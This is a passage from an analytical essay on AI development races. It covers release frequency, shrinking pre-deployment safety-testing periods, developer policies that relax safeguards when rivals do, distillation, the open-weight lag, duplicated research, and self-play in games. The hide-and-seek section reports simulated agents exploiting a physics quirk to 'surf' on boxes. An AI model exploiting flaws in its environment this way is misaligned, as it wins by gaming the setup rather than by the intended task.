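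Altman told CNBC that all the companies were releasing faster, partly because everyone was back from summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought the timing was not a coincidence. Noah Faro of the start-up Farsight said companies can anticipate a rival's launch because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers and can see when capacity becomes scarce, and because rumours spread quickly.

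Faro also pointed out that most of that week's releases, apart from Astra, were upgrades to existing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the result of years of research. A company can move a launch by a few days to answer a rival, but only if the research is already done.

Releases have also become more frequent over the longer term. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) reports that both companies announced new models on 22 September. OpenAI halved its prices, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than its predecessor, so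 the two were competing on price as well as ability.

Releases therefore became about four times as frequent, while the frontier's yearly gain on Epoch AI's capability index rose 2.3-fold, from 6 points to 14. At those rates, the frontier advanced 1.2 points between releases in 2023 and 0.7 points in 2026, so the number of releases exaggerates how much progress has accelerated.

A developer can turn a single advance into several releases. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and released the full version that December, during a series of daily announcements that Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) describe as "cleverly marketed". The Chinese essay *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (钛媒体, November 2026) calls the wider trend "release inflation" and argues that releases have become a performance target.

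Google's 2026 releases included small upgrades and large advances. By early September it had released three models in six weeks from its fast, cheap Flash line. The more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised at its developer conference, still hadn't appeared, according to Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points above its predecessor on the firm's index, a large gain.

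### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this "reckless", and the article attributed the change to the race with Google, Meta and xAI.

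When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In it, OpenAI says that reasoning methods let it improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. If safety advisers want more evidence, they can recommend slower "deep dives", which may include expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.

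Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, so the number of days alone doesn't show how careful a developer is. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects more recent figures from system cards and evaluators' reports.

| OpenAI model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Safety testers, as reported by the Financial Times | 6 months |
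| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods aren't strictly comparable. SecureBio studies biological risks, while METR's work centres on what models can do on their own. OpenAI also spent part of the six months making GPT-4 safer. An upgrade to a model that testers already know should take less work to test than a new generation. But even for GPT-5, a major release, the longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

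METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. That left little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch. Outside testers also can't easily demand more time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

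Some tests take longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low. Laboratory trials could measure the risk better, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic released eight flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 33 days. At that rate, it would release five more during a six-month trial.

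Some evidence, though, makes it hard to argue that developers simply test less than they used to. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) found six pages of assessment in the system card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the one for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. A longer document doesn't prove that the tests were better. Practice also varies within a single company. In March 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for GPT-5.4 Pro.

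Outside testers at OpenAI seem to have less time than in 2023. Rivalry is a likely cause, but automated testing and smaller upgrades would also have shortened the testing period.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. The framework normally requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it confirms that this has happened, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

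OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its safeguards do less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That is a fair point, but even weak safeguards can be more protective than a very careless rival's. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

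Under the clause, OpenAI can't skip safeguards merely because it expects a rival to release first. In its summer 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated all three versions of the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and described the safeguards it had added.

Relaxing safeguards for a High model would mainly affect its release. The clause also covers "Critical" capability, which could create new kinds of threat. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of models at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A rival's carelessness could therefore, in principle, affect how fast OpenAI develops models as well as how soon it releases them.

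Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. Under its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the new version as the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

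Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives rivalry as the main reason against unilateral commitments. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also cited slow government action, unclear test results and the difficulty of some safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

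The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

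Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to pausing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe the company broke its earlier commitments. Anthropic responds that the strictest requirements may be impossible for one company to meet. The change removes a possible obstacle to faster development, but nobody has shown that Anthropic would otherwise have paused in 2026.

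### What an earlier release adds to capability

Releasing a model earlier can bring in more revenue to fund further progress. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which AI models have a half-life in use of only six weeks. Suppose better models keep arriving, so that demand for a given model halves every six weeks even while its release is delayed. A three-week delay would then reduce the model's total use by 29%.

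Vercel's customers are software teams, which probably switch models more readily than most users. Being first with the best model may also be worth less than this suggests, because many businesses are content with cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) reports that, in data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, frontier models' share of business use fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September.

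Extra revenue speeds up capability gains only if the developer spends it on research. At the current growth rate of training compute, a developer that permanently raises its training budget by 10% reaches a given scale about three weeks sooner. But if the revenue comes from a rival's customers, the rival has less to spend, so the frontier advances faster only if the company that wins the customers uses the money better.

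Users also provide data. Their questions show developers where a model fails, and their reactions can help with post-training. This data matters most for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which have no verifiable reward, and less for mathematics and programming.

The remaining effect of a release is to show rivals what is possible, which may push them to spend more or change their plans. The code reds are good evidence that companies respond this way, but OpenAI's response took people away from other projects. Pressure from a rival's product can therefore slow work on the next advance.

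Cutting the delay before release also makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose a developer released one model in March 2023, six months after finishing it, and another in April 2026, only two weeks after finishing it. Over those 37 months, the public would see 42.5 months of underlying progress, so improvement would appear 15% faster than it was. Once the delay stopped shrinking, the apparent speed-up would end. This effect is far too small to explain the 2.3-fold rise on Epoch AI's index, even if testing accounted for the whole six months.

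### Models that developers hold back

Developers don't always release a model as soon as they can. Google at first gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon, although the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages over several days, after what Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* calls a month of "self imposed pacing". Governments can also delay releases. In July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* said that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

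An unreleased model may still speed up AI development. The company's researchers can use it to write code, run experiments and train its successor, without sharing its computing power with customers. Rivals can't study the model or train on its outputs, so keeping it private may lengthen the developer's lead. A rule that delayed releases by a month would slow capability gains only if developers needed the lost revenue or feedback to build their next models.

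## Do rival developers help or hinder one another's progress?

When a developer releases a new model, its rivals can test it, train on its outputs and try to work out how its makers built it. That saves them research and can speed up their progress. But rivals also hide results and repeat one another's experiments, which wastes chips and researchers' time. Whether several developers advance faster than one depends on which of these effects is larger.

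### How an advance spreads

Some knowledge spreads because developers publish it. DeepSeek, for example, published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO, which simplifies reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the largest companies also follow the research literature, so they can copy small developers as easily as small ones can copy them. Open weights reveal more than a paper does, because anyone can run, examine and modify the finished model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

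Researchers gossip, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some go from OpenAI to much smaller companies such as Mistral in France, and others leave universities for the big laboratories.

A rival can also learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did it in 1954. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. By Epoch's rough estimate, DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

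### The lag of open-weight models

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched Kimi's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and under this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

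The lag is longer on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons.

| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
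|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capability index | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's capability index | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| METR's time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

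The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Training aimed at well-known tests may therefore make open models look closer than they are. All these measures leave out models that companies have not released, so open models are probably even further behind the true frontier.

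The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for one index in June and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had warned against relying on the line because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

### How much distillation explains

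AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could get repeated use out of one expensive query.

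An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the American account supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

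Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold. It also requires only a modest amount of data. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But much smaller models can't learn everything the original can do. When DeepSeek distilled R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models can also do well on particular benchmarks and poorly elsewhere. To reason well in many settings, a model probably still needs its own reinforcement learning, which takes chips and engineering.

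In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth. If computing power accounts for half of all progress, the gap alone would leave a developer nearly nine months behind. By this rough calculation, a threefold saving in computing power would reduce the lag to four and a half months, close to the lag on Epoch's index.

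Distillation could therefore explain much of how Chinese developers keep up. But better engineering that saved as much computing power would produce the same lag, so the calculation doesn't settle the dispute. It also assumes that the gap in training compute is as large as the gap in total spending, when it may be smaller. The official's premise is doubtful too, since Epoch's estimates of the open-weight lag, which mostly concern Chinese models, rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first months of 2026. Given how few chips the Chinese developers have, the question is why the lag has grown so little.

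### Catching up and moving ahead

Distillation can't directly advance the frontier, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

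Copying can still advance the frontier indirectly. A developer that saves money by copying can spend it on new ideas, and one that has nearly caught up needs a smaller discovery to take the lead. This matters most among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are close enough that copying a method might put one of them ahead.

Suppose two leading developers each make discoveries worth 7 points a year on a capability index. If neither learns from the other, each improves by 7 points a year. If each learns of the other's discoveries after six months, and the discoveries are different and add up, both improve by 14 points a year. The delay leaves each of them 3.5 points behind where immediate sharing would put them, but that gap doesn't grow. Secrecy lasting a few months therefore does much less harm to progress than secrecy lasting years.

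The example assumes that the developers would make the same discoveries whether or not they shared them. A company that expects rivals to copy its work immediately has less reason to pay for it, and in Gan's model complete openness slows the race because nobody can get ahead. Some secrecy may therefore be needed for companies to invest in making the discoveries.

### What rivals waste

Developers keep a good deal secret even when they publish a model's weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Failed experiments are probably even harder to learn about, because a company has little reason to save its rivals from repeating them.

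Spending figures suggest that developers behind the leaders still have to do much of the research themselves. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, although they could follow the leaders' published work. Even a developer that fully understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Some of the repeated work is useful, because it can confirm a result and it gives researchers a better understanding of the method they reproduce. Nobody has measured how much of the leading laboratories' research duplicates a rival's.

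Dividing the chips among rivals also limits the size of each training run. If three equal developers pooled their chips, they could train a model with three times as much computing power. At the current rate of growth, each would otherwise reach that scale about eight months later. If larger training runs account for half of all progress, the pooled model would be about four months ahead in ability, an advantage that laboratories could not get by sharing papers.

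### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI models found both proofs.

The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid with *n* rows, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some terms that the permanent adds. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of steps must grow at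 least as fast as e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds exceed every fixed power of *n* once *n* is large enough, so both proofs establish the conjecture, but Anthropic's result is stronger.

张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP≠VNP, announced on the same day, share some ideas but differ in some key steps. Anthropic's computer-checkable version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000. The second proof confirmed the result, and its different steps might help with other problems. But it did not bring the answer any sooner, and OpenAI could have used the same chips on a question that Anthropic wasn't working on.

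Two attempts did, though, make it more likely that at least one company would succeed. The short interval between the releases also doesn't show when each company found its proof. OpenAI might have had one ready and released it because Anthropic had released its own. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies had also announced, on 26 October, that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis says, roughly, that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger. Famous problems attract several teams more often than ordinary research questions do, so these cases probably overstate how much work AI developers duplicate.

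### One lab or three

How much duplication matters depends on what a lab can do with more chips. Suppose one lab has all the available chips and a hazard rate of 0.2 a year for some breakthrough, which gives an expected wait of five years. Suppose instead that the chips are divided equally among three labs that don't share their findings.

| What more chips do for a lab | Three labs with independent chances | Three labs trying the same thing |
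|---|---|---|
| Square-root returns | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| Proportional returns | 5 years | 15 years |

With square-root returns, a lab needs four times as many chips to double its hazard rate, perhaps because it tries its best ideas first. A lab with a third of the chips then has a rate of 0.2/√3, or 0.115 a year, which is 58% of the single lab's rate. If the three labs' chances are independent, their rates add up to 0.346 a year and the expected wait falls to 2.9 years. Independence requires the labs to pursue different approaches, so that one lab's failure does not change the likelihood that another will succeed.

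If all three labs run the same experiments, they succeed or fail together, so the combined rate is only 0.115 and the wait rises to 8.7 years. If returns are proportional to chips, each lab has a third of the original rate. Independent labs then match the single lab's five-year wait because their rates add up to the original, while labs that duplicate one another take three times as long.

Rivalry would have to triple the total number of chips to offset complete duplication. Each lab would then have as many chips as the single lab had, and the expected wait would return to five years under either kind of returns. Two out of every three chips would have to be ones that nobody would have bought without the race, which would be a large increase even for an industry growing this fast.

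Complete duplication is unlikely, however. With square-root returns and the same total number of chips, three labs match a single lab if their work amounts to about 1.7 independent attempts. If rivalry doubles the number of chips, 1.2 is enough. Three labs whose work overlaps heavily but not completely could therefore be faster than one. The result could change if the breakthrough needed one enormous training run, because a lab with a third of the chips might then have no chance until it acquired more.

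The 2.9-year figure also depends on having three separate efforts, but they could share one owner. In principle, a single lab that divided its chips among three teams would be at least as fast, though Intel's experience with two processor designs suggests that one owner may struggle to keep several approaches going.

### A single Western project

Some people have proposed merging the Western (mostly American) AGI projects, or closing all but the leading one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how this would affect competition, security and the distribution of power.

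Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging Western developers into a single project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Separate companies also have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and a merger would weaken those incentives.

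The argument that a merger would speed up development rests on pooled computing power. One project could train larger models, and its researchers would have no reason to keep findings from one another. In the three-lab example with square-root returns, merging labs that had completely duplicated one another's work would cut the expected wait from 8.7 years to five. Hadshar and Davidson accept that pooling would help but list other effects that might cancel out this benefit. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

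Critics go further and expect one large project to be slower. Its speed would depend on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. When several companies compete, the best-managed one can pull ahead, and a single project might be managed worse than that company. Critics also reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began, whereas a single AI project would merge several well-funded developers that already exist.

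Some who argue that rivalry speeds progress cite nuclear fusion. They say public money went mostly to one design, the large doughnut-shaped reactor called a tokamak, and that progress then slowed for decades because alternatives went unfunded. Others answer that fusion lacked the necessary magnets and materials, and that the field may have concentrated its money because fusion was hard. We can't tell from one case which explanation is right, and the record of Bell Labs is no more decisive.

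In the three-lab example, if the labs completely duplicate one another's work, merging them still saves time unless poor management cuts the project's hazard rate by more than 42%. If the labs pursue independent approaches, merging them into one lab with one approach lengthens the wait from 2.9 years to five, even under excellent management. Today's developers fall somewhere between these cases. If they merged, they would also lose whatever investment their rivalry attracts, unless a government replaced it.

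A merger's effect on the American lead over China is just as uncertain. China might respond by merging its own projects, leaving the lead unchanged or even smaller. A single American project would be easier to protect from spies, but its models would be a more tempting target, and a rival that stole the weights would have the leader's finished work. If the merger did lengthen the lead, the project could slow down later, when AI became more dangerous, and still stay ahead. Hadshar and Davidson warn that slowing down might be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China. They tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, whatever its effect on the pace of AI progress.

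## How quickly did self-play produce superhuman game players?

Self-play trains a system against copies of itself, so even a single AI project without rivals could use it. In board games, it has taken programs from random moves to superhuman strength within days. It matters to a race because it replaces scarce human examples with computation. A company can buy more computation, but it can't quickly increase the number of Go masters. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that records of expert decisions are often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that they may limit how good a program trained on them can become. Self-play needs chips and a simulator instead, so a developer that doubles its chips can play about twice as many training games a day.

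### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules and random play, and improved by repeating a loop.

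The loop starts with a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result, *v*, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A tree search then tests these proposals by playing ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, and at every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *kP*√*N*/(1 + *n*).

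Here *Q* is the average predicted result of the positions the search has reached through that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *k* is a constant. The search tries moves with a high *P* early. The second term shrinks with each try, so a move gets many more tries only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path.

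The share of simulations that each move received gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own. AlphaGo Zero uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to π and its prediction closer to the actual result. The network learns to estimate immediately what took the search 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better estimates.

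The improved network also became the next opponent. DeepMind regularly tested the newest version in 400 games against the best previous one. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it played both sides in the next 25,000 training games. AlphaGo Zero therefore always had an opponent of its own strength, and no human teacher could have played that role for millions of games.

### One update in numbers

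Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. For one position it is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π*ₐ* log *pₐ* + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted result, *v*, with the actual result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the probabilities that the network and the search assign to each move *a*, written *pₐ* and π*ₐ* respectively. The third discourages large values of the network's weights, θ, so that the network doesn't memorise its training games.

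In an invented position with three legal moves, the network predicts *v* = 0.1, slightly better than an even chance, and the player goes on to win.

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Search's probability | Network after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 320 | 20% | 48.7% |
| B | 30% | 1,120 | 70% | 31.4% |
| C | 20% | 160 | 10% | 19.9% |

Without the third term, the loss is 0.81 for the result plus 1.14 for the moves, or 1.95. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose training adjusts the outputs directly instead of through the weights, with a step size of 0.1. The prediction then rises by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18, to 0.28. The move probabilities shift slightly towards the search's (last column), and the loss falls to 1.64. A real update averages over 2,048 positions, and AlphaGo Zero's first run made 700,000 updates in three days.

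### From backgammon to StarCraft

Self-play is much older than AlphaGo Zero. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon to play backgammon. After 1.5 million games against itself, it lost to a leading human player by a single point over 40 games, so it was close to the best humans but not clearly better. Silver and Schrittwieser note that TD-Gammon relied on hand-designed features, and that similar methods in Go had reached only a weak amateur level.

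*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind used its own AI chips, called TPUs, to train a separate network for each game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an attempt to get the same kind of result with far less computation.

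Video games are harder in some ways, because players can't see everything and must choose among a great many actions many times a minute. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, at Dota 2, a game between teams of five. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human players from nearly a million recorded games rather than starting from scratch.

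| System | Game | Self-play | Training time and hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | 1.5 million games | – | Lost by 1 point over 40 games to a leading human |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | Go | 4.9 million games | 3 days, 64 GPUs to update the network | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | Go | 29 million games | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
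| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games | 9 hours, 5,064 TPUs | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours, 5,064 TPUs | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games | 34 hours, 5,064 TPUs | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
| KataGo | Go | 4.2 million games | 19 days, up to 28 GPUs | 239 wins in 400 games against ELF OpenGo |
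| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years of play | 10 months, hundreds of GPUs | 2–0 against the world champions |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Followed training on human games | 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |

Stockfish, Elmo and ELF OpenGo were already superhuman programs, so beating them was a harder test than beating a person. AlphaStar's result is weaker because it was among the best StarCraft players but not clearly ahead of all of them. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

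### Hours, chips and years

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, but 5,000 of its TPUs were generating games during that time. That amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or 2.3 years on a single chip. Its full Go run took 34 hours and used about 19 chip-years.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. If a game lasted about 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken more than 12 years, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

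Better methods later reduced the computation needed for superhuman play. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Wu reports that KataGo surpassed it with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. To estimate how much each improvement contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in shorter training runs and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength.

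| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65× |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games finish | 1.37× |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Making the search try unlikely moves, but leaving these tries out of the training targets | 1.25× |

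Multiplied together, these give a speed-up of about 9, and Wu suspects that longer runs would have shown a larger one. The first and third depend on features of Go and account for a factor of about 2.6. The other four are general methods and account for about 3.6. Even the general methods may not help equally in every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best way to divide computation in Go need not be the best way in chess.

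KataGo's efficiency gain means that a follower in a race can soon repeat a leader's result with little compute. But it did not reduce the compute used for training. By 2022, KataGo's strongest network had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times as many as the original run.

The training times also leave out years of research. Tree search of this kind dates from 2006, and the type of network that AlphaGo Zero used came from image recognition. DeepMind had already built several versions of AlphaGo, and it tuned the search settings with networks from earlier runs. OpenAI Five's ten months included many changes to the program and the game. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new version beat the old one in more than 98% of games.

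The earlier AlphaGos also help show how much of the gain came from dropping human data. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that reinforcement learning can do much better than programs that rely on human expertise. In DeepMind's direct comparison, AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake an identical network trained only to copy human moves. But AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero while starting from human games and handcrafted features, had already beaten top professionals 60–0.

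On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play without human examples, 5,185. About three-quarters of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human data, so removing that data was not the main source of speed. Much of the improvement probably came from better network design. In a separate test, using a newer type of network and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points.

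### Agents that set each other harder tasks

In Go, self-play makes the opponent stronger but leaves the game the same. In a 2019 hide-and-seek study, OpenAI tested whether competition could also produce new kinds of tasks. Teams of simulated hiders and seekers played in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when none of them was visible, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Neither team earned a reward for using the objects.

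At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million rounds to learn to use ramps to climb in, and about 10 million later the hiders began locking the ramps out of reach. After 380 million rounds in total, the seekers found they could climb onto a box and move it while standing on top, which let them "surf" to a shelter and look in. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

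Each side's solution created a new problem for the other, so OpenAI did not have to design a series of lessons. This is the best argument that competition between copies can speed up learning as well as provide practice. But the agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds to learn a handful of tricks, and new tasks could come only from the objects OpenAI had put in the simulation. The surfing trick also relied on a quirk of the simulated physics and would not work in a real room. Hide-and-seek training helped the agents on three of the five related tasks OpenAI tested.

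### What games provide

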